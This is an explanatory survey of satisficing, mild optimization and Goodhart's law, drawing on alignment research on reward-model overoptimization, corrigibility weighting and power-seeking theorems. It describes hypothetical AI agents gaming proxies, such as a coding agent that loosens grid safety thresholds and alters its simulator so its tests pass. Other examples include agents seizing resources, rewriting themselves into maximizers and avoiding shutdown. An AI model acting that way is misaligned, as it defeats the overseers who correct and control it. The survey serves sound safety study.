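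Drexler suggests using models that predict human approval to flag plans like this one. Such a model is another proxy, though it may be harder to get a high score from it with an empty van. He also points out that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it doesn't have. If the planning program only assigns routes and has no access to the scanners, it cannot use the depot trick, however much computing it has, unless it finds a way to influence the drivers or the scanning system.

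### Ranking safety goals above the task

Designers can give safety goals strict priority over the task instead of penalizing side effects. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) does this for corrigibility, which means remaining open to correction and shutdown. The design's five separate goals, in order of priority, are to defer to a person, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The task reward has an upper and a lower limit, and the goals' weights are far enough apart that no gain on lower goals can make up for a failure to defer.

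In the simplest version, the assistant can disable its off switch and act, wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off, or switch itself off. Its deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 100 for deference, 70 for preserving the switch, 60 for truth, 50 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, and the task reward lies between −10 and 10. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 200 points. Truthfulness also ranges from −1 to 1, so it can offset at most 120 of these points. Irreversible effects can offset 50 and the task 20, for a total of 190. Acting can't gain points for preserving the switch, because it requires disabling it. The assistant therefore waits, though it would not if the task could earn 1,000 points.

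More computing strengthens this design, because Nayebi proves the result for an assistant that chooses optimally. For an assistant with imperfect planning and imperfectly learned goals, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × goal error),

where both errors are in points and C gets larger as the gaps between the weights get narrower. Free computing can reduce the planning error to zero, but it does not correct the goals. In the example, the gap between 200 and 190 makes C at least 0.1. A goal error of 2.5 points is then enough to raise the limit to 100%, at which point it guarantees nothing. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk lies in how well the system learns each goal, and in the data and evaluation that this learning depends on.

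The ranking also leaves the assistant to maximize task reward within the first four goals. The truthfulness goal forbids it from scanning parcels as "delivered" at the depot only if its designers count the scan as a statement by the assistant. If they count it as merely an action, the firm has to rely on the person who approves the plan to notice the trick. The proof that people benefit overall assumes an overseer who switches the assistant off whenever they should expect this to be better than letting it act.

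### How each method responds to more computing

| Method | What sets the stopping point | What happens as computation grows |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a fixed weight | A maximum ratio to the cheapest plan | The ratio holds until someone changes it, and the plan may be optimal or exploit a flaw |
| Search with a cost budget | A maximum plan cost | The budget holds until someone changes it, and any plan within it may come first |
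| Threshold strategies in games (Bansal and colleagues) | A maximum total cost, such as battery capacity | The speed advantage stops mattering, but the threshold still leaves room for other goals |
| Satisficing exploration (Arumugam and colleagues) | The information needed to find a better option, weighed by β | Nothing changes unless simulation can replace real trials |
| Robust satisficing (Long and colleagues) | A target cost above the best in the records | The program finds the least fragile plan more reliably and still accepts the target cost |
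| Optimization inside limits | A service level, safety margin or resource budget | Plans move closer to the limits and exploit more of the errors in them |
| Charges for resources and side effects (Drexler) | Charges that developers choose | The system cuts whatever they charge for more thoroughly, including useful work if the task measure is flawed |
| Ranked safety goals (Nayebi) | Priority weights and a bounded task reward | Planning errors shrink, while errors in the learned goals remain |

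## Does more optimization make things worse when the objective is flawed?

When its objective is flawed, an agent can have more reason to stop searching as computing becomes more abundant, because a longer search finds more options that score well without being good. But some errors only make the chosen option look better than it is, and an agent whose estimates contain only such errors should keep searching.

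### Disappointment without loss

Suppose every option is worth exactly 0, but an agent estimates each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent takes the option with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 1.54 among 10 options, 2.51 among 100 and 3.24 among 1,000. This gap between the chosen option's estimated and actual value is called the optimizer's curse. It widens as the agent examines more options, but the agent loses nothing by examining them, because every option is worth 0.

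When options differ in value, searching brings real gains. Let V be an option's true value, X the error and U = V + X the estimate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value an agent should expect when V and X are independent and normally distributed. If both average 0, it is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

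If V and X have equal variance, an option is worth half its estimate on average. An estimate of 4 then means an expected value of 2, and an estimate of 3 means 1.5. Halving every estimate doesn't change how the options rank, so the top-rated option still has the highest expected value.

The ranking can go wrong when some errors are larger than others. Suppose one option in a hundred has errors ten times as large. If such an option has an estimate of 15, its expected value is 15/101, or about 0.15, but an agent that ranks options by raw estimate will prefer it to an ordinary option with an estimate of 4. The table shows the average result of taking the highest estimate.

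| Options examined | Winner's estimate, equal errors | Winner's true value, equal errors | Winner's true value, 1% of options with tenfold errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

An agent whose estimates are all equally unreliable should lower its expectations but keep searching. If a few estimates are very unreliable, the agent does worse with 1,000 options than with 10, because among 1,000 the highest estimate is nearly always one of the unreliable ones.

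### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four ways a measure can fail as a target under Goodhart's law, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. One of these, regressional Goodhart, is the optimizer's curse, where the measure equals the goal plus noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets better players than one who picks at random, but they are not as good as their height suggests.

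In extremal Goodhart, strong optimization reaches options where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as in the plan where the driver scans every parcel at the depot. In causal Goodhart, raising the measure does nothing for the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent manipulates the measure, as a driver might after learning that the firm pays by the scan. According to Demski and Garrabrant, as optimization increases, the four types tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A measure that has worked under weak optimization may therefore fail under strong optimization.

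The depot trick shows how a systematic error can make true value peak and then fall as optimization increases. Suppose again that one candidate plan in a thousand uses the trick and scores 1, while the other plans have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the other plans' scores equal their true values, but a plan that uses the trick has a true value of 0. With best-of-n, the average true value of the chosen plan rises to about 0.94 at 30 draws, then falls to 0.37 at a thousand and to less than 0.01 at five thousand. If a small share p of the candidates use the trick, the best number of draws is about 1/√p, so a firm that doesn't know p can't tell where to stop.

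Errors that are independent of true value can also make search useless if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, the score is 10, and true value follows a standard normal distribution. If the error follows the same distribution, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. If instead the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 30,000 times as likely as the even split. The high score is then evidence of a large error and provides almost no information about true value.

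In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an agent that picks at random among options scoring above a threshold, which they suggest could model a satisficer. They prove that if the error in the scores is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of an option picked without looking at scores. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit.

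### Rise and fall in reward models

Researchers have measured this effect in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want.

Measuring how far the two diverge would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

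To measure how far optimization had moved a language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution of responses P and the original distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all responses x. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and large when the new model often gives responses that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

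- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the initial gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the method and the proxy model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The gain is gone at d = 4, which is a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Best-of-n increases optimization pressure so slowly as samples are added that an ordinary user might never see the decline.

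Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results of a later run of up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores. The size of the language model being optimized had little effect on where the gold score peaked, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

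Regressional Goodhart can't explain the decline if the noise is normal and independent, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy model may learn that longer answers are better because this holds in its training data, and keep rewarding length when answers are already too long. The researchers thought their language models were too weak to cause adversarial Goodhart and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable ones. The gold model is also a proxy, and the experiments don't measure how its scores differ from what people want.

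The same problem occurs in direct alignment, where a language model learns directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

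### Stopping early and staying close

If performance rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined how often such a peak occurs. They built small decision problems, such as grids to cross and random networks of states, in which they knew both the true reward and the proxy. As they optimized the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, stopping short of full optimization would have gained nothing.

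Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function rises fastest in one direction. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. After enough of these changes in direction, raising the proxy further may lower the true reward.

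Suppose the designers know that the true reward's direction lies within 30 degrees of the proxy's. Any step less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction must then raise the true reward, because it is less than 90 degrees from the true direction. A step at 70 degrees might lower it. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the decline in true reward. The guarantee requires a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. If the proxy's actual error is smaller than that limit, the optimizer may stop too soon.

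Another remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for undesirable features of a solution. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, so the language model maximizes its expected reward minus a multiple of its KL divergence from the original model. This favours responses that the original model could plausibly have given. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

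A KL limit offers some protection against the depot trick. A program that always used the trick would have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the original mix of plans. With a limit of 2.4, which is the divergence of best-of-30, the highest-scoring mix allowed uses the trick only about 3% of the time. To choose the limit well, the firm would have to know how common the trick is, just as it would to choose the number of draws.

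A KL penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed, because rare responses can score so highly that a tiny change in behaviour raises the average substantially. Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A new model that gives such responses 1% of the time has an average reward of at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08, less than half that of best-of-two. If the new model instead gives responses that score above a million, but only once in 100,000 times, its average is still at least 10 and the divergence falls to about 0.00015. If the high scores are errors, this model is no more useful than the original, because nearly all of its responses are the same as the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes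 and a KL divergence from the original as close to zero as one likes.

The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths, at a KL divergence of more than 13. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, a weaker penalty would help, but Kwa and colleagues think that errors in real reward models probably depend on quality.

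A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but not every systematic failure. For example, the bound limits the depot trick to a score of 1, which is also the score of a perfect delivery plan.

### How far more data moves the peak

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M used to train a proxy from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter language model and used the proxy to pick the best of n responses, for n up to 8,192. This is optimization at inference time, because the language model stays fixed while the number of responses grows.

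The highest gold score at any number of samples grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve proportional to log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but tests on the two larger proxies favoured the square root. The pattern persisted when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of training under a KL penalty.

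They explain the pattern with a model in which the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When K is small, the limit on optimization restricts the gain, and more computing helps. Once K exceeds the other term, only more data can raise the ceiling on the gain. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. More data also adds little, because doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

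These experiments measured how high the gold score peaks, so they give little evidence of how steeply it falls afterwards. They also used a model's scores as the truth, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to later work. The experiments add to the earlier results a reason why abundant computing alone can't raise the peak. *Take Goodhart Seriously* makes a related distinction between errors in training. More computing reduces the error from not finding the best solution to the training problem. But learning from limited data changes the problem itself, so more computing then gives a more exact solution to the wrong problem.

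### Why not maximize a corrected objective?

An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable could correct them before choosing. In the earlier table, it would divide the estimates of the unreliable options by 101 and the others by 2, after which examining more options would never hurt. Demski and Garrabrant give a case where a correction reverses the ranking. The true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the score is 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. An option that scores 10.5 is almost certainly worth 0.5, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2, so the agent should take the option that scores −8.

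If each option's corrected score equals its expected true value given all the agent's evidence, then the average corrected score of the agent's choices equals their average true value, and raising one raises the other. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. With such a score, stronger optimization may stop bringing gains, but it can't cause a loss on average. The agent rejects the depot plan because it gives the plan a low score, so its restraint comes from maximizing well, as critics of satisficing would expect.

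Demski and Garrabrant see two problems with relying on such corrections. The calculation is often intractable, and the agent can trust the result only if the truth is among the possibilities it considers. Unlimited computing would solve only the first problem. If the firm tells its program about the depot trick, the program can lower that plan's score. But if the program has never considered that a driver might scan parcels and leave them in a ditch, it will give that plan a full score. Suppose the correction removes 99% of the tricks, so that only one candidate in 100,000 is still a trick. Best-of-n then peaks at about 300 draws instead of 30, but with enough draws it still almost always picks a trick.

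A careful agent could allow for tricks it has not thought of by distrusting unfamiliar plans. If a familiar plan is worth 0.94 and an unfamiliar one scores 0.999, the agent should take the unfamiliar plan only if the chance that it is worthless is below about 6%. The agent has to estimate that chance and may get it wrong. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent's prior beliefs can anticipate the flaws in proposals that a search has selected for looking good by those same beliefs.

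Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem about part of this problem. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid these two changes, but the agent might find others. To prove how much information a safe objective must contain, Marklund and colleagues first consider a corrected proxy, which gives each outcome its expected true reward given what the designers have communicated. Under the theorem's conditions, maximizing even this proxy leads to catastrophe unless the designers supply an enormous amount of information.

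The theorem does not refute the case for correction, because its agent knows how its actions affect the world but does not treat the present arrangement as evidence of what people want. Engineers set the grid's thresholds for a reason, and an agent that took this into account would expect harm from loosening them. If it used all its evidence correctly, it would do at least as well on average as an agent that left the grid alone, since leaving it alone is one of its options. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extension allows outcomes within a group to share a value, but still assumes that the values of different groups are unrelated.

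Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent update its objective as it works, by watching how people react and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. A maximizer that did this would have its own reason to ask the firm before trying an unfamiliar plan, because the answer might change its choice. But it would not ask about the ditch plan if it was already confident that plan was good.

A fixed limit on optimization does not depend on the agent noticing its own mistake. Best-of-30 rarely selects a trick that only one candidate in 100,000 uses, even if nobody has thought of that trick. But the limit also makes the program miss better plans that don't use tricks, which an accurately corrected maximizer would find. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable limit can exist, but they don't show how to find it. Designers have to choose the limit based on what they know about how often high-scoring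 plans go wrong. One proposal, the quantilizer, needs only an estimate of the average error across a distribution of actions they already trust.

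## Does a "good enough" goal restrain a capable agent?

The simplest way to make an agent stop at good enough is to put a threshold in its goal. Designers can cap the utility function or let the agent accept any plan whose expected utility is high enough. A weak agent with either kind of threshold will usually behave sensibly, but perhaps only because it can't do much else.

### One pink car

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent whose task is to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the agent can never be certain that the first car is pink, because its camera may be faulty or someone may repaint the car overnight. A plan with a 99.99% chance of success therefore ranks above one with a 99.9% chance.

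Suppose each camera after the first removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. If the agent is 99.9% sure with one camera, the second raises expected utility by 0.0009, the third by 0.00009 and the fourth by 0.000009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing in the agent's goal counts against adding cameras. More generally, according to Arbital, an agent that can improve on any plan by spending one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule) will use all the energy it can get. It may also paint more cars in case something happens to the first.

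Free computing doesn't remove this doubt, because the doubt comes from the world and not from an unfinished calculation. In some tasks, acquiring more computing power also improves the agent's chance of success. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) recounts Marvin Minsky's example of a program that has to prove a single mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computers to get the best chance of finding a proof. Turner argues that the program may well predict that nobody would want this, but it ranks plans by their chance of success, not by whether people would approve.

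The cap does discourage some dangerous plans. Suppose the agent is already 99.9% sure of success and considers seizing a paint factory. If the attempt failed, people would shut the agent down and repaint the car, so the attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. An agent that wanted as many pink cars as possible might try with a 1% chance, if the factory could paint a thousand cars. A reader of Armstrong's LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) similarly argues that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because doing so would arouse opposition. This protection depends on the agent having a real chance of losing, so it weakens as the agent becomes more capable.

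Designers could also subtract utility for the resources the agent uses, as Drexler suggests. If the deduction is 0.00001 units per camera, the agent adds the second and third cameras but not the fourth, though the deduction may not apply to cameras it takes over from a neighbour. A penalty for side effects can fail too. Arbital points out that the agent would try as hard as possible to reduce its measured impact to zero, which could make the measure fail if it has even a subtle flaw.

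### Accepting anything above 0.95

Since pursuing tiny improvements causes the trouble, designers might tell the agent to ignore them and let it carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Painting the car and checking it once would qualify, so the agent would be free to stop there.

The rule permits mild plans but does not require them. A plan that turns a whole country into a car-painting operation, with a 99.999999% chance of producing at least one pink car, also has an expected utility above 0.95. Both this plan and the ordinary one satisfy the rule, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

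A threshold can also permit carelessness. Arbital's *Other-izing* describes a satisficer that has a policy worth 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, it could follow a policy worth nothing 3% of the time and still meet the threshold. Designers would find this disturbing even if the agent's goal were exactly what they wanted.

If utility has no upper limit, the rule also permits absurd gambles. Another reader of Armstrong's post considers a satisficer that values paperclips and has an aspiration level of 9. A plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips yields 10 paperclips on average, so it qualifies, though it will almost certainly produce nothing. Capping each outcome's utility at 9 before taking the average would exclude the gamble. A threshold on expected utility is therefore safer when the utility function is bounded, as in the pink-car task. Even with both the threshold and the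 bound, the agent may accept the plan that takes over a country.

### Which acceptable plan does the agent find?

If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, as the parcel program did with a fixed limit of 60 minutes, the order of its search determines which plan it chooses.

Suppose a weak agent considers plans in random order. It can think of 90 ordinary plans that would meet its threshold of 0.95, such as buying a tin of paint or hiring a painter. It can also think of 900 drastic plans, such as seizing a factory, but it would bungle all of them, so none meets the threshold and it always chooses an ordinary plan. If the agent becomes skilled enough to carry out the drastic plans too, all 990 plans qualify, and it chooses a drastic one about 91% of the time, although its goal and threshold haven't changed.

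This argument assumes that drastic plans outnumber ordinary ones among those a capable agent could carry out, that the search is as likely to find any given drastic plan as any given ordinary one, and that nothing else in the goal counts against drastic plans. Nobody has measured the proportions of drastic and ordinary plans in a real agent.

A different search order can reverse the result. An agent that considers the shortest plans first will probably buy a tin of paint before it considers seizing a factory, though short plans are not always mild, as the depot trick shows. An agent that has learned from people to propose what a person would do also tends to find ordinary plans first. Such an agent is mild mainly because of where its plans come from, and the threshold only rules out plans that aren't good enough.

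Searching for the most promising plans first has the opposite effect. If the agent's heuristic accurately predicts each plan's chance of success, the first complete plan it considers will have close to the highest chance available, so the threshold hardly affects which plan it chooses. Designers who want an efficient planner have a reason to build it this way.

### When the acceptable plan is a new agent

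One acceptable plan may be for the agent to change itself. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can rewrite its code or build a successor, it will create only agents that think similarly in that respect. An agent that values only paperclips is reflectively stable in its values, because it would build only agents that value paperclips.

Satisficers have a weaker property called reflective consistency. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer. Armstrong's argument for this applies to any agent that accepts every plan with an expected utility of at least θ:

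1. The agent has a strategy S that reaches θ.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function, knowledge and abilities could also follow S. It would depart from S only for something it expected to be better.
3. Putting the maximizer in charge therefore gives an expected utility of at least θ, so becoming the maximizer is also an acceptable plan.
4. If S is complicated and rewriting the agent's code is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach θ.

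In symbols, the first three steps amount to

E[U | maximizer in charge] ≥ E[U | satisficer in charge] ≥ θ.

Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers. The argument also assumes the agent can trust the rewrite. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance the new version would pursue a useless goal, the rewrite is worth at most 0.9, and an agent with a threshold of 0.95 will reject it. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes when rewriting its code, so this protection also weakens.

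The first three steps show that a satisficer's goal permits it to become a maximizer. But if staying a satisficer also meets the threshold, the agent has no reason to prefer either option. Only the fourth step makes the change likely, and it depends on the agent finding easy plans first.

A reader called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to modify itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to play a game that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so she expects 8.5 on average. As a maximizer, she would hold out for the 10 and expect 9. Becoming a maximizer is the only way to bring her expected total up to her target, so she does it before the toss.

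Sally needs the rewrite because she makes each decision separately. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 and then do so. Armstrong accepts this but is not very reassured, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. The example also limits the claim that satisficers are reflectively consistent, because Sally can't approve of a successor that thinks as she does and would therefore fall short of her target.

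Another reader objected that Armstrong had defined satisficers badly. The reader argued that if being satisfied is part of what the agent values, it belongs in the utility function, which should rise to 9 and then stay flat. An agent with that function gains nothing by switching to an uncapped one. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. Satisficers as he defined them only tend to become maximizers. The critic's agent has no reason to rewrite itself as an uncapped maximizer, but it has the same reason as the pink-car agent to keep reducing doubt.

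Designers could forbid the agent to rewrite itself, but it could still build a maximizer to do the job. That helper might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had met its goal. In a mild version of this, the parcel program, which needs a route of 60 minutes or less, could hand the task to an anytime planner that would keep improving the route until something stopped it. Arbital adds that an agent's own thinking contains many steps where taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. A ban on maximizing would have to cover all these steps, unless the agent ran only on fixed, simple algorithms that its designers knew did not maximize.

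Armstrong later described a "doubly bounded satisficer" that resists becoming a maximizer because it tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper bound. Suppose its bounds are 0.45 and 0.55, and it must choose between two prizes whose values will each fall at random between 0 and 1. A maximizer would take the larger prize, which averages 0.67, so becoming one would put the agent's expected utility above the upper bound. Choosing a prize at random averages 0.5, which is within the bounds.

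This counterexample is only partial. The agent could still become a maximizer of a different function, which equals 1 when utility is between the bounds and 0 otherwise. It could also get around the upper bound by randomizing. If the bounds in the pink-car task are 0.95 and 0.96, the agent could build a maximizer with 95.5% probability and otherwise do nothing. That plan qualifies because its expected utility is about 0.955, but it nearly always creates the maximizer. An upper bound on expected utility therefore doesn't limit how drastic the agent's methods can be. Arbital describes the quantilizer as a more promising design, partly because it does not treat becoming a maximizer as equally acceptable.

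### Counting the goals that lead to power

An agent that never changes itself may still try to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so an agent gains power by reaching states from which it can bring about more outcomes. An agent that has been shut down can do almost nothing, so avoiding shutdown usually counts as seeking power in this sense.

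That result concerned agents that act optimally, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficing does not avoid the problem. Their proof depends on whether changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. They call a decision-making method retargetable if it has this property.

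Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent's utility function makes it choose the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's would make it choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's would make it choose the apple. Every utility function that leads to the ghost therefore has two rearranged versions that lead to fruit.

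Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks with equal probability among the options whose expected utility is at least t. Their theorem compares a smaller set of options, A, with a larger set, B. B contains n copies of A if n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a separate part of B and leave the full set of options unchanged. If B contains n copies of A, then at least n times as many rearranged versions of any utility function make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B.

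Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. Two of them give the ghost 0, so with a threshold of t = 3 the agent always chooses fruit. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit meet the threshold, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. No assignment makes the agent more likely to choose the ghost than fruit. The table also shows the results for a lower and a higher threshold.

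| Threshold t | Assignments favouring fruit | Ties | Assignments favouring the ghost | Average chance of choosing the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 |

With t = 7, only the best outcome qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. The last column stays the same because each outcome receives each utility equally often. An agent that always picks something, and whose choice depends only on utilities, will therefore choose each outcome a third of the time on average. If shutdown were one outcome and staying on gave access to a million others, such an agent would choose shutdown in about one case in a million, whether it maximized or satisficed. The theorem also covers agents that *minimize* expected utility, and quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution.

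"Most" here refers to the rearranged versions of each utility function. The theorem does not imply that most agents people build will seek power, or that a given satisficer probably will. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly describes these results as general tendencies across possible goals, not facts about any fixed agent. Ties do not count for either side, so the theorem can hold even if most versions leave the agent indifferent. It also holds for an agent that ignores its goal and picks outcomes at random.

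The theorem doesn't apply just because one set has more options than another. Suppose an agent can have a cherry for certain or choose between two gambles. One gives a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, and the other reverses the odds. Two of the three fruits are worth 10 and the third is worth 0, and the agent accepts any option with an expected value of at least 8. If the cherry is the worthless fruit, both gambles qualify. If the apple or the banana is worthless, the gambles have expected values of 3 and 7, so only the cherry qualifies. The cherry is therefore favoured in two of the three cases, even though there are more gambles. Real plans often have uncertain outcomes too, so counting options isn't enough to show that the theorem applies to them.

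Capability affects whether an agent is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose an agent earns a reward for the items it holds at the end. It can find a key in the first room but has to leave the room to find a sword. If the key is worth more, a capable agent can stay in the room, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in these rewards could make it get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect a stronger algorithm called Go-Explore to be much more retargetable. The weak agent stays in the first room because it can't get out, just as the weak car painter never seizes a factory because it would fail.

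### How much the counting shows

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorems of this kind give little support to fears of catastrophe. He directs his objections at the 2021 result but expects many of them to apply to its extensions. One objection is that an agent might seek power, in the sense of putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. Concluding that the agent would disempower humanity requires a further claim about its goals, which the theorems do not supply.

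Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, so designers would have an easy way to make the agent harmless. But a sophisticated agent would presumably see that the states are nearly the same and value them alike. In that case, we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown also relied on that number.

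The example of 90 ordinary plans and 900 drastic ones has the same problem. Counting each shade of pink as a separate plan would raise the number of ordinary plans. The proportions are informative only if they reflect how often a particular agent's search would propose each kind of plan.

Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about an actual agent by rearranging its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more likely to commit one. He argues that an agent that has learned its values from reasonably well-chosen training is in a similar position. The objection is strong when training reliably produces the intended goal, but much weaker when the designers can't tell which goal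 the agent has learned.

None of this makes a satisficer safer than a maximizer. Thorstad expects restraint to come from what an agent values and how it learned those values, which could restrain a maximizer just as well. The theorem establishes only that switching from maximizing to satisficing does not by itself remove the tendency to keep options open, which is a narrower claim than a prediction of catastrophe.

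Others doubt that the tendency is strong enough to predict much. According to Clark, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased toward choices that leave them more choices later. But Gallow does not think we should give better than even odds that such an agent will promote its own survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, no option gives the agent clearly more power than the others, so the tendency can't help predict what it will do. It suggests the tendency will be more predictive when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, a "good enough" threshold would be least reliable in the situations where its failure would do the most harm.

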